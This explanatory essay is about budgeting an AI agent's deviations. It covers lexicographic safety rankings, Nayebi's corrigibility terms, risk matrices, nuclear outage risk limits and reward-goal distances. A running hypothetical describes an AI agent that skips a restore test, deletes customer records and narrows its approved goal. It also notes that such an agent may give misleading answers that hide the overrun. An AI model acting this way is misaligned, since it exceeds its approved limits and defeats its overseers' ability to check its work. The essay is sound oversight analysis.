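A strict ranking replaces the single score for an outcome with a vector whose entries are in order of priority. Lexicographic comparison ranks two vectors by the first entry where they differ and ignores everything after it, as alphabetical order does with words. If the first entry is the chance of avoiding permanent loss and the second is the value of the work, (0.99, 10) beats (0.98, 1,000), and (0.99, 12) beats (0.99, 10).

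Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that such rankings need not be arbitrary. His theorem, which Shakerinava and colleagues restate, drops von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom but keeps completeness, transitivity and independence. Preferences satisfy those three axioms exactly when they can be represented by assigning each outcome a vector of some fixed length and comparing the probability-weighted averages of those vectors lexicographically. If the vectors have length one, this is ordinary utility.

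Different vectors can produce the same ranking. Adding any multiple of the first entry to the second leaves the ranking unchanged, because the second entry matters only when the first entries tie. But adding part of the second entry to the first could change the ranking, because the value of the work would then count toward safety.

Overseers who put irreversible effects first can therefore be as consistent as those who use a single budget. They reject only the claim that some small enough chance of losing the whole database is exactly as bad as a few wasted machine-hours. The theorem doesn't show that they are right to reject it, or how long the list should be.

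Shakerinava and colleagues shorten the list to two entries with an axiom they call Safety First. Under this axiom, one outcome is critically unsafe, such as losing the whole database, and any gamble with a chance of that outcome, however small, ranks below every gamble with none. Together with the other axioms, this means the overseers first compare the chances of safety, and compare the value of the work only if those chances are equal.

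In this model, a safe outcome gets the vector (0, value) and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). If a run has a 1% chance of losing the database and is otherwise worth 1,000, its average vector is (−0.01, 990). It ranks below a run that is certain to keep the database but is worth only 10, whose vector is (0, 10).

When Shakerinava and colleagues extend the model to sequences of events, an unsafe event makes everything after it irrelevant to the ranking. Because all unsafe outcomes count as equally bad, after one permanent loss the agent has no reason to avoid a second. The unreachability measure had the same flaw with the hundred vases. A longer vector could rank some losses as worse than others, but someone would have to choose the order.

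### A planning example

In an example from Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent takes four steps through a small map. Some states give a reward. Leaving a green, red or blue state carries a 10% chance of an unsafe event. From the green state, the agent can go right toward a high reward or left toward a lower one, and going left is safer. From the red state, both directions are equally safe.

Suppose, for example, that the agent has a 0.9 chance of staying safe each time it leaves a dangerous state, and that it leaves one such state if it goes left from green and two if it goes right. Its chance of staying safe is 0.9 on the left and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on the right, so it goes left, however large the reward on the right. From red, the chances are equal and cannot decide between the two directions, so the agent goes right for the higher reward. It needs both the chance of safety and the reward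 to plan, because the reward alone would give the wrong choice at green.

Agents of this kind share several convenient properties with ordinary agents that maximize one reward. Some fixed rule for choosing actions is best from every starting point, and it needs no randomness or memory of earlier steps. In the constrained models behind separate budgets, the best policy may need randomness, as with the slow test, and the best fixed rule may depend on where the task began. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute this difference to the axioms, because constrained models violate independence as well as continuity.

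Their proof requires future steps to count for less than present ones in every entry of the vector. The Safety First model doesn't meet this condition, because it gives an unsafe event the same weight whenever it happens. Tasks with a fixed number of steps avoid the problem if the agent tracks how many steps remain.

Shakerinava and colleagues also compare three ways to plan a path past an unsafe region. With a penalty for risk, the best path cuts through part of the region to save distance. With a limit on risk, the path depends on the limit. The lexicographic path stays completely outside the region, as would a path with a limit of zero. But if no completely safe path exists, a limit of zero has no solution, while the lexicographic rule selects the least risky path. They acknowledge that objectives that allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice.

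### Training agents to follow a ranking

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, gave agents two separate rewards, one for the task and one for limiting their impact. The impact reward is the change in a potential, which is a score assigned to each state of the environment. Undoing a change therefore cancels its penalty, apart from any discounting of later rewards, but in Turner's budget it uses up more units. The potential fits the argument for putting irreversible effects first, because corrected mistakes drop out of the total, leaving the permanent ones.

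They tried several ways of choosing actions, all based on lexicographic ordering, and found a previously unreported problem. Agents learn their estimates by trial and error, so the estimates are noisy. In a strict ranking, a tiny error in the first estimate can decide the choice, however large the difference in the second. Sometimes an agent stopped doing anything useful during learning.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, deal with such small differences by adding slack, an amount by which an action may fall short of the best and still count as equal to it. Their first family of algorithms keeps a separate estimate, for each objective, of the future reward each action will bring. At every step the agent does the following:

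1. With a small probability, it takes a random action in order to keep learning.
2. Otherwise it starts with all available actions and keeps those whose estimate on the first objective is within the slack of the best.
3. From these it keeps the actions within the slack of the best on the second objective, and so on down the list.
4. It picks at random among the actions that remain, observes the result and updates every estimate.

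In one version, the update for a lower objective assumes that the agent's next action will also pass the filters for the higher ones.

The table gives invented estimates for three ways of handling the old records.

| Action | Safety estimate | Reward estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Copy, then delete | 0.990 | 2 |
| Move to cheaper storage | 0.989 | 9 |
| Delete at once | 0.900 | 20 |

With no slack, the agent copies and deletes the records because of a difference of 0.001 that may be noise. With a slack of 0.005, copying and deleting the records counts as no safer than moving them to cheaper storage, so the agent moves them. With a slack of 0.1, it deletes them at once.

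To guarantee that the agent learns the true lexicographic optimum, the slack must be positive but smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions. The designers generally can't know that difference in advance. For larger slacks, Skalse and colleagues prove a weaker result. In the long run, the agent's total shortfall on the first objective is at most

slack / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. A slack of 0.005 with γ = 0.99 gives 0.005 / 0.01 = 0.5, which is half of a safety score that runs from 0 to 1. The slack is in effect a small deviation budget that renews at every step, so a harmless-looking figure can allow a large total.

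A second family of algorithms adjusts the agent's policy directly. These algorithms improve the first objective, then improve the second more slowly, applying a penalty if the first falls more than a small tolerance below the level already reached. The penalties work like those that replace limits in constrained models.

### How the trained agents compared

Skalse and colleagues tested both families in three simulated worlds, running each method ten times in each world. They compared the families with three constrained methods. One limited the average cost, another kept average reward and cost within set ranges, and the third allowed at most a 5% chance of exceeding a cost limit. The cost limits were 10 for balancing a pole on a cart, 5 for crossing a grid and 1 for driving through an intersection.

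| World | What counted as cost | Slack, first family | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | leaving a safe region | 0.1% | The first family earned the most reward of the fairly safe methods |
| Grid | entering unsafe squares | 5% | The first family was safest but earned nothing. The second earned the most |
| Intersection | collisions | 5% | No method was much safer than random driving |

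The lexicographic methods did better overall, but not by enough to show that ranking makes an agent safe. On the cart, agents from the first family sometimes left the safe region, although an agent can earn high rewards in that task without leaving it. On the grid, the same method mostly stayed near the start.

At the intersection, the agents could not learn to avoid collisions, so they learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. It is dangerous when the harm is irreversible, because an agent that cannot prevent crashes should stop driving. The algorithms also don't guarantee safety during learning, so an agent might cause irreversible harm before it learns to avoid it.

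Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, object that these methods either need a short list of possible actions or still trade objectives against each other during training. Their method works for continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint. It first learns the top objective without restrictions. It then assigns a value of minus infinity to every action that falls short of the best by more than a set slack, and learns the next objective using only the remaining actions. The agent therefore takes an excluded action with probability zero, even while learning the lower objectives.

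This turns the ranking into a single score, which seems to conflict with the view that a strict ranking needs a vector. It works because of the slack and because no finite reward can make up for minus infinity, which also means the score cannot determine how much of a budget a deviation uses. The protection still depends on the first stage, where the agent learns what is unsafe by trying actions without restrictions.

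### Nayebi's five ranked terms

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks four safety terms above task reward. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown by people. In the basic version, the agent can act at once and disable its off-switch, wait for a person's approval, or shut itself down. Its total score is a weighted sum of the five terms, shown here with invented weights that meet the required conditions.

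| Rank | Term | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waiting for approval | −1 to 1 | 11 |
| 2 | Keeping the off-switch working | −1 to 0 | 8 |
| 3 | Telling the truth | −1 or 1 | 6 |
| 4 | Low impact on other goals | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| 5 | Task reward | −1 to 1 | 1 |

The combination is a single sum with large gaps between the weights, although Nayebi calls it lexicographic. An agent that acts without approval loses 2 × 11 = 22 points. It gains nothing on the second term, because waiting already keeps the switch working. It can gain at most 19 points on the other terms (12 for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 2 for the task), so waiting is always better.

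The gap between the last two terms depends on how small an impact can be. The weights above rest on the assumption that any impact scores at least 0.5, which subtracts 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points, more than the 2 points the task could add. An impact of 0.3 would subtract only 1.5 points, so the agent could accept it for the sake of the task. The impact term, adapted from Turner's attainable utility, is averaged over the outcomes the agent believes possible, so a 1% chance of destroying something valuable may register as an impact of only about 0.01. The task could then outweigh that risk, which a true lexicographic ranking would never allow.

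Nayebi's order also differs from one that puts irreversible effects first. It ranks waiting for approval highest and low impact fourth, so an agent may cause an irreversible effect if a person approves it. Allowing approved exceptions suits long tasks better than an absolute ban, provided the person has time to examine the request.

Nayebi proves an upper limit on the chance of failure for agents that learn these terms imperfectly. With the weights above, the limit is about 2.5 times a combined measure of errors in the learned terms and in planning. To guarantee a chance of failure below 1%, the combined error must stay below about 0.004 points, on a scale where task reward alone spans 2 points. At an error of 0.4 points, the limit exceeds 100% and provides no guarantee.

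The version for longer tasks has a more serious problem. It requires each safety margin, the least the agent loses by breaking a rule, to exceed

2 × (sum of the weights) × γ / (1 − γ)

taking the largest possible task reward as 1. The margin for low impact is smaller than the fourth weight, while the first four weights together are more than four times the fourth. The condition can therefore hold only if 2γ / (1 − γ) is below 1/4, which means that γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward one step ahead at less than a ninth of the same reward now, and one two steps ahead at less than an eighty-first. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between weights when γ is close to 1, but no choice of ordered weights removes this ceiling. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent that plans a migration over hundreds of steps.

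### Three strengths of priority

"Irreversible effects first" can mean strict priority, priority above a threshold, or a gate that blocks listed actions. Suppose an agent has four ways to deal with the old records; the figures are again invented.

| Option | Chance of permanent loss | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the records alone | 0% | 50 |
| Copy them, check the copy, then delete | 0.1% | 80 |
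| Compress them in place with an untested tool | 30% | 95 |
| Delete them without a copy | 100% | 100 |

**Strict priority** selects the option with the lowest chance of loss, so the agent leaves the records alone. It gives up 30 points of work to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk. Safety First describes this rule, the only one of the three in which even the smallest difference in risk determines the choice.

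**Priority above a threshold** treats all risks below a set level as equal. With a threshold of 1%, the agent copies the records and then deletes them. If no option is below the threshold, it takes the least risky one. The threshold needs to cover the whole task, because 100 independent actions, each with a 1% risk, have a 63% chance of causing at least one permanent loss. Overseers who let each action use up part of a total allowance have in effect created a separate budget for irreversible risk.

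**A gate that refuses listed actions** checks an action's type without estimating its risk. If the list contains only "delete without a copy", the gate allows the agent to compress the records, even if compression has a 30% chance of losing them. A longer list would help, but the overseers would have to think of each dangerous action in advance. But the gate doesn't need a probability or a trained preference, so it works even if the agent badly misjudges the danger. It can also stop the task when every remaining option is on the list, whereas the other two rules select the least risky option unless stopping is one of the choices.

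## Can the exchange rates be justified? Severity scores and nuclear outages

A list of forbidden actions needs no exchange rates, but overseers who want a total still have to weight every other deviation, and those weights may just be numbers a committee chose. Engineers have scored unlike faults on common scales for decades, with mixed results. Manufacturers have long scored faults by multiplying grades that a team agrees on in a meeting. Nuclear plants in the United States instead calculate how much each piece of out-of-service equipment adds to the chance of an accident.

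### Severity times occurrence times detection

Failure mode and effects analysis is a method for listing the ways a product or process could fail and deciding which to deal with first. A team gives each failure three grades from 1 to 10, for how severe its effect would be, how often its cause occurs, and how easily existing checks would miss it. Multiplying the grades gives the risk priority number:

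risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Suppose a team grades two possible failures in the database migration. Permanently losing customer records gets 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, so its number is 10 × 2 × 5 = 100. Running late into the working day gets 4 × 5 × 5 = 100. By this measure the two failures are equally urgent, even though the lost records can never be recovered and the delay would disrupt one morning of work.

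Like the reversibility classes, the grades only put failures in order, so the tie depends on the numbers assigned to them. If the team changed the value of severity grade 4 to 4.5, the late migration would score 112.5 and rank above the lost records, whereas at 3.5 it would score 87.5 and rank below them.

Multiplying the scores also sets exchange rates that nobody on the team chose. Raising the detection score from 1 to 2 doubles the product, and so does raising the severity score from 5 to 10. The formula therefore gives a slightly weaker check the same weight as a jump from moderate harm to the worst harm on the scale.

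The product would make sense with real quantities, because multiplying a failure's frequency by the chance that the checks miss it and by the loss in dollars gives an expected loss. Grades are a poor substitute because the real quantity can change hugely from one grade to the next. Suppose occurrence grade 5 stands for 1 in 2,000 and grade 2 for 1 in 1,000,000. The more common failure is then 500 times as frequent, but the formula gives it only 2.5 times the weight.

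### Why carmakers dropped the product

In 2019, the Automotive Industry Action Group in the United States and the VDA, the German carmakers' association, published a joint handbook that dropped the risk priority number. They objected mainly that multiplying the scores for severity, occurrence and detection gives all three equal weight, so very different failures can get the same number.

The handbook replaced it with a table that gives each combination of grades a high, medium or low priority for action. The priority depends first on severity, then on occurrence, then on detection. The table gives the lost records medium priority and the late migration low priority, which sensibly breaks the tie.

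A failure of the highest severity still gets low priority if its cause almost never occurs, so severity does not have lexical priority in the table. A committee also had to fill in every cell. The table avoids meaningless arithmetic, but its ratings cannot be added up, because nobody can say how many medium priorities equal one high priority. An overseer therefore cannot use it to work out how much of a budget an agent has used, although it can help a team decide what to fix first.

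### What Cox proved about risk matrices

A risk matrix is a similar tool with two scales. It is a grid with grades of probability along one side and grades of severity along the other, and its cells are usually colored green, yellow or red. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people praise such matrices as the tool of choice when there is little or no data. Most people who oversee AI agents have that little data.

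Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, compared the colors with the size of each risk, taken as probability times severity. Weak consistency requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell. Even this modest requirement rules out many designs. Suppose both scales start at zero and the corner where both are low is green. A red cell in the lowest-severity row would contain some risks with severity close to zero, so their product would also be close to zero. Some risks in the green corner are larger, so no cell in that row can be red. A red cell also can't share an edge with a green one, because some risks on the green side would be larger than some on the red side.

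Many matrices in use fail tests of this kind. The petroleum engineering magazine JPT describes a review in which most of the papers had inconsistently colored matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. It adds that no scientific method exists for setting the ranges of the grades, so many practitioners use the ranges in their company's guidelines.

Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when more likely harms tend to be less severe. Suppose a matrix divides the probability and severity scales at 0.5. It rates a risk "low" if both values are below 0.5, "medium" if one is above, and "high" if both are. Suppose also that the probability and severity of every risk add up to 0.75.

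| Risk | Probability | Severity | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | low |
| B | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | medium |
| C | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | medium |

In this case, every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low, so choosing between the two at random would work better than following the ratings. The management blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that such patterns are quite common. An agent's deviations probably follow one too, since small overruns are frequent and losing a whole database is rare.

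The proof assumes that probability times severity is the right measure. Someone who puts irreversible effects first might approve of the matrix ranking B above A. But they would have no reason to want C above A, since C is the mildest of the three.

According to Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), simple scores that add up weighted factors can still outperform intuition, as long as someone checks their predictions against what happens. Cox found little research that had checked risk matrices this way. A company could check its scores for agents by recording the points charged to each run and comparing them, some months later, with the losses that followed.

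### Converting nuclear outages into one risk

A nuclear reactor has spare safety equipment, such as a second pump in case the first fails. When one piece breaks or needs maintenance, the plant may keep running for a fixed time, such as seven days, but must then shut down if the equipment is still out of service. These time limits came from experience, some risk analysis and engineering judgment, so they too were partly chosen by committee.

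Plants can now apply to extend these times by calculating the risk. The method comes from NEI 06-09-A, a guideline by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts the guideline on the terms in its *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*. According to the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, plants had applied for 71 reactor units by the end of September 2025, and the agency had approved 65 and was reviewing the other six.

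The common unit is the added probability of core damage, meaning serious damage to the reactor's fuel. Each plant has a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how equipment failures, human errors, fires and floods could combine to cause core damage. Engineers run the model with the equipment available and again with it out of service. The difference is the rise in the yearly frequency of core damage, which they multiply by the length of the outage:

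added probability = rise in yearly frequency × hours out of service / 8,760

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. In an invented example, a reactor has two identical pumps, and an event that requires at least one of them happens once in 100 years. Each pump fails to start 1% of the time, and the core is damaged if neither starts. With both pumps available, the yearly frequency of core damage is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000,000. With one pump out for repair, it is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The outage raises the frequency of core damage by almost exactly 1 in 10,000 per year.

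The guideline allows an added core damage probability of 1 in 100,000 for an extended outage. The time allowed is the limit divided by the rise:

0.00001 / 0.0001 per year = 0.1 years = 36.5 days

A separate rule caps every extension at 30 days, so the plant has 30 days to repair the pump.

The guideline also sets a budget of 1 in 1,000,000 for a large early release, in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes early in an accident. The plant must stay within both budgets, so the shorter time applies. The table uses invented figures.

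| Out of service | Rise in core damage per year | Rise in large releases per year | Days under core damage limit | Days under release limit | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pump | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 36.5 | 182.5 | 30 |
| One pump and a generator | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 7.3 | 36.5 | 7.3 |
| A valve that seals the reactor building | none | 1 in 50,000 | no limit | 18.3 | 18.3 |

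One day without both the pump and the generator uses as much of the core damage budget as five days without the pump alone. Anyone who doubts this exchange rate can trace it back to how often pumps and generators fail. The second budget is needed to count the valve outage, which would use none of the core damage budget because the valve's failure does not make core damage more likely.

### Recalculating when the plant changes

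The allowed time depends on everything that is out of service at once, so operators must recalculate it when something else changes. For planned work, they must recalculate before the change. For an unexpected failure, they have 12 hours or the original fixed time, whichever is shorter. They may skip the recalculation if the change lowers the risk.

Suppose the generator fails on the tenth day of the pump repair. The first ten days used 0.0001 × 10/365, or 2.7 in a million, which is 27% of the limit. The remaining 73% lasts 5.3 days at the higher rate, so the plant must finish the repairs within about 15 days of the pump going out, instead of 30. If that deadline has already passed when the operators calculate it, the plant has to begin shutting down. In the NRC's example, it has 36 hours to complete the shutdown.

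Operators also have to consider common causes of failure. If a pump failed because of a bad batch of bearings, the other pump may have bearings from the same batch. Suppose this raises the second pump's chance of failure from 1% to 5%. The rise in core damage frequency is then 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000 per year, and the allowed time falls to 7.3 days.

If the original fixed time runs out before operators have worked out how far the problem extends, they can either put the higher chance of failure into the calculation or take extra precautions, not already counted in the calculation, to protect the remaining equipment. With precautions alone, the allowed time could stay at 30 days even though nobody knows whether the second pump is sound. Operators would then be using judgment in place of the higher chance of failure, which would be the hardest number to estimate.

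Precautions are compulsory once an outage has used, or is expected to use, a tenth of either limit. They may include postponing other risky work or speeding up the repair. For the single pump, the outage reaches that threshold after 3.65 days.

The full limit is mainly meant for unexpected problems, which gives operators a reason to present routine delays as unexpected. In questions about a draft of the guideline, NRC staff raised the possibility of abuse through unscheduled extensions of planned maintenance. An agent with an emergency reserve would have the same opportunity if it could decide what counted as an emergency.

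### Where the calculation does not apply

If both pumps were out, every event that required one would damage the core. The core damage frequency would be 1 in 100 per year, and the budget would last 0.001 years, or just under nine hours. The rules don't allow the plant to use those nine hours. Once a system can no longer perform its safety function, operators must shut the reactor down or follow the fixed instructions for that case, whatever the calculation shows.

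The NRC bases this ban on defense in depth, the principle that a plant should have several independent layers of protection rather than rely on one. In November 2016, the agency suspended approvals under an earlier version of the program, largely because of how that version treated the loss of a whole function. Operators therefore cannot use the budget to justify going without the last layer of protection, even though its exchange rates are based on decades of equipment records.

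The guideline also prohibits plants from voluntarily entering a state in which the core damage frequency exceeds 1 in 1,000 per year, however briefly, so they can't offset an extreme risk by making it very short. And because each outage gets a new budget, plants must periodically add up the risk from all their extensions. Together these must add less than 1 in 100,000 per year to the core damage frequency, so a single extension that used most of its own limit would also use most of the year's allowance.

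### What the nuclear rates rest on

Core damage is too rare for engineers to check the final numbers directly. If 100 reactors each had a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the guideline's maximum for a plant's total, we would expect one case per century. But pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and the program uses each plant's own operating records. Outside engineers also review the models. The conversion therefore combines many small estimates that people can check, using a model of how accidents happen.

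The NRC says most uncertainties matter little for these decisions because they affect the calculations with and without the equipment in similar ways. That is convincing for an error that adds the same amount to both, since subtracting one from the other removes it. It is less convincing for an error in the failure rate of the equipment still in service. If the second pump fails 2% of the time instead of 1%, the rise in risk doubles and the time allowed under the core damage limit drops from 36.5 days to about 18.

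The model also can't supply the limits themselves. How much added risk is acceptable is a policy decision, as it is for rocket launches.

A more important restriction for agents is that the plants' method converts many causes into one outcome. The plants don't have to judge how bad core damage is compared with a lost day of electricity, for example, because every outage in the calculation adds to the risk of the same accident. They use a separate budget for a different outcome, the large early release. In the database migration, this method could compare a skipped restore test with an untested compression tool, since both may lead to lost data. Comparing lost data with machine-hours would still require a judgment about what the data are worth.

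On July 1, the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules that would extend the use of such calculations. One part of the proposal, described in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let plants use numerical risk results to show that a change to the facility causes no "more than minimal increase" in risk. This test helps determine which changes need the agency's approval in advance. The models, already used for temporary outages, would therefore have more influence over permanent changes.

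### How the NRC prices a skipped assessment

The nuclear rules also set how much a skipped step counts. A plant must assess the risk before maintenance. The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026), a part of its inspection manual that took effect in May, explains how inspectors should treat a plant that skipped this assessment.

They calculate the added probability of core damage that the plant should have found. If the plant made no assessment, the whole amount is its "risk deficit". If it made a flawed one, the deficit is the difference between the correct figure and the plant's own. For example, if one pump was out for 438 hours, the added probability is 0.0001 × 438 / 8,760, or 5 in a million. A plant that skipped the assessment has a deficit of 5 in a million, while one that estimated 3 in a million has a deficit of 2 in a million.

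Inspectors then grade the deficit by color. Before any credit for precautions, a finding is white if the deficit is above 1 in 1,000,000, yellow above 1 in 100,000 and red above 1 in 10,000. The benefits of some precautions are impossible to quantify, so the manual gives fixed credits. Precautions from one or two categories, such as making staff aware of the risk or shortening the work, reduce the calculated risk by about a factor of three. Precautions from three or more categories reduce it by a factor of ten. These credits depend on how many categories a plant used, not how well the precautions worked, so even the best example of a causal model contains some numbers set by committee.

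The NRC acknowledges that failing to assess the risk may not significantly increase a plant's expected overall risk. The danger is that a risky situation may last too long because nobody has noticed it. The deficit counts all the risk the plant ran unknowingly, including risk it would have accepted after a proper assessment. That may be a good way to deter plants from skipping assessments, but it overstates the harm done by skipping one.

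### The price of the skipped restore test

For a deviation budget, a better price is the chance that the check was needed times the loss it would have prevented. The restore test in the database migration matters only if the backup is broken, the test would have revealed this in time for a repair, and someone later needs the backup:

price = chance backup is broken × chance test reveals it × chance someone needs backup × loss prevented

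Suppose there is a 5% chance that the backup is broken, and the test would reveal 90% of such faults. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that someone will need the backup in the 30 days before the next scheduled test, and that a failed restore would cost $200,000. The price is

0.05 × 0.9 × 0.02 × $200,000 = $180

If a machine-hour costs $3, skipping the test is as bad as using 60 extra machine-hours. In the table of invented charges for the migration, the committee set the charge for skipping it at 15 points, or 15 machine-hours, which was too low by a factor of four.

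The same formula weights other skipped steps, so skipping a courtesy email no longer counts the same as skipping the test. Skipping the test would count ten times as much if the database were worth ten times as much.

As with the nuclear outages, the price depends on how long the exposure lasts. If an engineer runs the test the next morning, the company is exposed for one day instead of 30. Assuming the company is equally likely to need a backup on any day, the price falls from $180 to $6. Charging by the day would give the agent, or the people running it, a reason to complete a step it had skipped.

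The calculation needs four kinds of data:

- the share of past restore tests that failed
- the share of broken backups that passed the test anyway
- how often the company had to restore data after a migration
- what each lost restore cost in repairs, refunds and lost business

A company can get the first figure from its own test records, and that figure doesn't depend on which AI model performs the migration. The second is harder to get, because a fault that the test misses shows up only when a real restore fails. The third depends partly on the agent, since a careless one makes restores more likely, so the company would have to estimate it again after switching models. The loss is usually the least reliable figure, as it was in Chen's tests, because a company that has never lost a database has no record from which to estimate the cost.

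Like the charge based on lost options, this price leaves out the value of what the overseers would have learned from the test about how far to trust the agent, so the true cost may be more than $180.

### Testing a verdict against its rates

Overseers can rarely determine exact exchange rates, but they can check whether the decision depends on them. The simplest test is to vary one rate at a time and find where the decision changes.

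In the migration, the other three deviations add up to 74 points: 4 for machine-hours, 50 for the deletion and 20 for the narrowed goal, a figure that has problems of its own. Skipping the test adds 60, which brings the total to 134, over the limit of 100. The agent would stay within the limit only if skipping the test counted for 26 points ($78) or less. With the other figures unchanged, 26 points corresponds to a 2.2% chance that the backup is broken.

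The verdict now depends on whether more or less than 2.2% of backups are broken. This is a better question than whether lost records are worth 61 points or 62, because the company can answer it from restore tests, though perhaps not quickly. Suppose 3 of its last 200 tests failed, or 1.5%. That would put the agent within its limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%, so the true rate could easily be above 2.2%. At the same failure rate, the company would need roughly 1,300 tests to rule out a rate above 2.2%.

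Changing one exchange rate at a time can miss cases where several are wrong together. A fuller check tries every combination of low and high values for the uncertain rates. The margin of error above gives a range of 4 to 52 points for the skipped test. Suppose the overseers think their rates for the deletion and the narrowed goal could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The totals, including 4 points for machine-hours, are then as follows.

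| Skipped test | Narrowed goal | Total if deletion costs 25 | Total if deletion costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 43 | 118 |
| 4 | 40 | 73 | 148 |
| 52 | 10 | 91 | 166 |
| 52 | 40 | 121 | 196 |

Three of the eight totals are within the limit of 100. At the high value for the deletion, every total exceeds the limit, while at the low value only one does. The overseers should therefore find out what the 12,000 records were worth before they spend months collecting data on backups. The combinations are not equally likely, so three out of eight is not the probability that the agent stayed within its budget.

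A gate could use the same ranges to decide when to involve a person. It would allow an action if the total stays within the limit even at the highest rates, and block it if the total exceeds the limit even at the lowest. Anything in between would go to a person, including this migration, whose total ranges from 43 to 196. The method protects the company only if the ranges reflect the real uncertainty in the rates, because overseers who are too sure of their rates will choose narrow ranges and rarely learn that a decision was close.

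Some decisions don't require exchange rates. If one way of doing the migration uses fewer machine-hours than another, skips fewer of the same steps and deletes fewer of the same records, it uses less of the budget at any positive rates. Overseers who are choosing between plans, rather than checking one plan against a limit, can therefore rule out the worse one without deciding how much a lost record should count.

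## Can a change of goal be charged to the budget?

Comparing plans this way works only while the goal stays the same, because the charges change if the agent changes the goal. The charge for skipping the restore test is $180 because the company could lose data, and the charge for deleting the old records is 50 points because someone may need them.

### How a narrower goal makes a deletion free

Suppose the 12,000 deleted records belonged to inactive customers, and these customers account for 40% of the $200,000 the company would lose if a restore failed. The table shows the cost of the migration under the approved goal and under the agent's narrower one, with a point still worth $3.

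| Deviation | Goal: "every customer" | Goal: "active customers" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 extra machine-hours | 4 | 4 |
| Skipped restore test | 60 | 36 |
| 12,000 records deleted | 50 | 0 |
| Inactive customers not moved | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 134 | 40 |

When charges are computed under the agent's new goal, a run that was over the limit of 100 is 60 points under it. Overseers therefore have to compute every charge under the original goal, using a list of rates that the agent cannot edit.

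That rule is necessary but leaves gaps. A gate charges nothing for customers the agent never moves, so the 20 points appear only when someone counts the customers on the new server, perhaps after the company has wiped the old one. The gate may also rely on the agent for information, and an agent with the narrower goal may answer no when asked whether anyone needs the old records.

Charges under the original goal also cover only what the agent has done or is about to do. A changed goal affects every later decision, so overseers would want to know how much harm it could still cause. Researchers who study reward functions have a way to bound that harm.

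### Measuring the distance between two goals

A reward function expresses a goal by giving each step a number. Comparing two reward functions by these numbers is misleading, because doubling every number changes no decision, while two sets of tiny numbers can be almost identical and still rank every option in opposite order.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores differences with no effect on the best behavior. One such difference is shaping, which adds a bonus for reaching a state and takes it back when the agent leaves:

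new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Φ is any score for states, and γ is the discount factor. Over a long run the added terms cancel, apart from one that depends only on the starting state. EPIC removes shaping by adjusting each reward with averages over other states and actions. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions, which ignores their scale:

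distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The result runs from 0 for equivalent goals to 1 for opposite ones.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of distances that also ignore how a reward is divided among an action's possible results, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. These distances divide each adjusted reward function by its overall size before comparing the two. The distance is zero exactly when both goals rank all policies in the same order.

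### A three-outcome example

The calculation is short for a single choice among a few outcomes. Suppose the migration can move every customer, leave the inactive ones on the old server, or delete the inactive ones. The scores are invented, and the worst loss is measured in points under the original goal.

| Goal | All moved | Inactive left behind | Inactive deleted | Distance from original | Worst loss |
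|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original in other units | 220 | 160 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Move active customers, delete nobody | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0.26 | 30 |
| Empty the old server, preferably by moving everyone | 60 | 0 | 30 | 0.50 | 45 |
| Move active customers | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0.50 | 60 |

Comparing the original goal with "empty the old server" starts with subtracting each goal's average of 30, which leaves (30, 0, −30) and (30, −30, 0). Dividing each by its length, √(30² + 30²) ≈ 42.4, gives (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71, 0). The difference between them has length 1, and halving it gives 0.5 on EPIC's scale from 0 to 1.

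An agent that wants to empty the old server would still move every customer if it could, so its behavior would look correct. But if the new server ran out of space, the agent would delete the inactive customers instead of leaving them on the old server. Gleave and colleagues use the same pattern of preferences to show why someone who watches an agent in only one environment can miss a wrong goal.

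The worst loss also covers plans with uncertain results. A plan with an even chance of moving everyone or leaving the inactive customers behind averages 30 points under the "empty the old server" goal, the same as deletion with certainty. Under the original goal, that plan averages 45 points and deletion scores 0, so an agent with the new goal could switch from the plan to deletion and lose 45 points.

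The last row is the goal the agent adopted in the migration. All three outcomes satisfy it equally, so the goal does not stop the agent from choosing the worst one.

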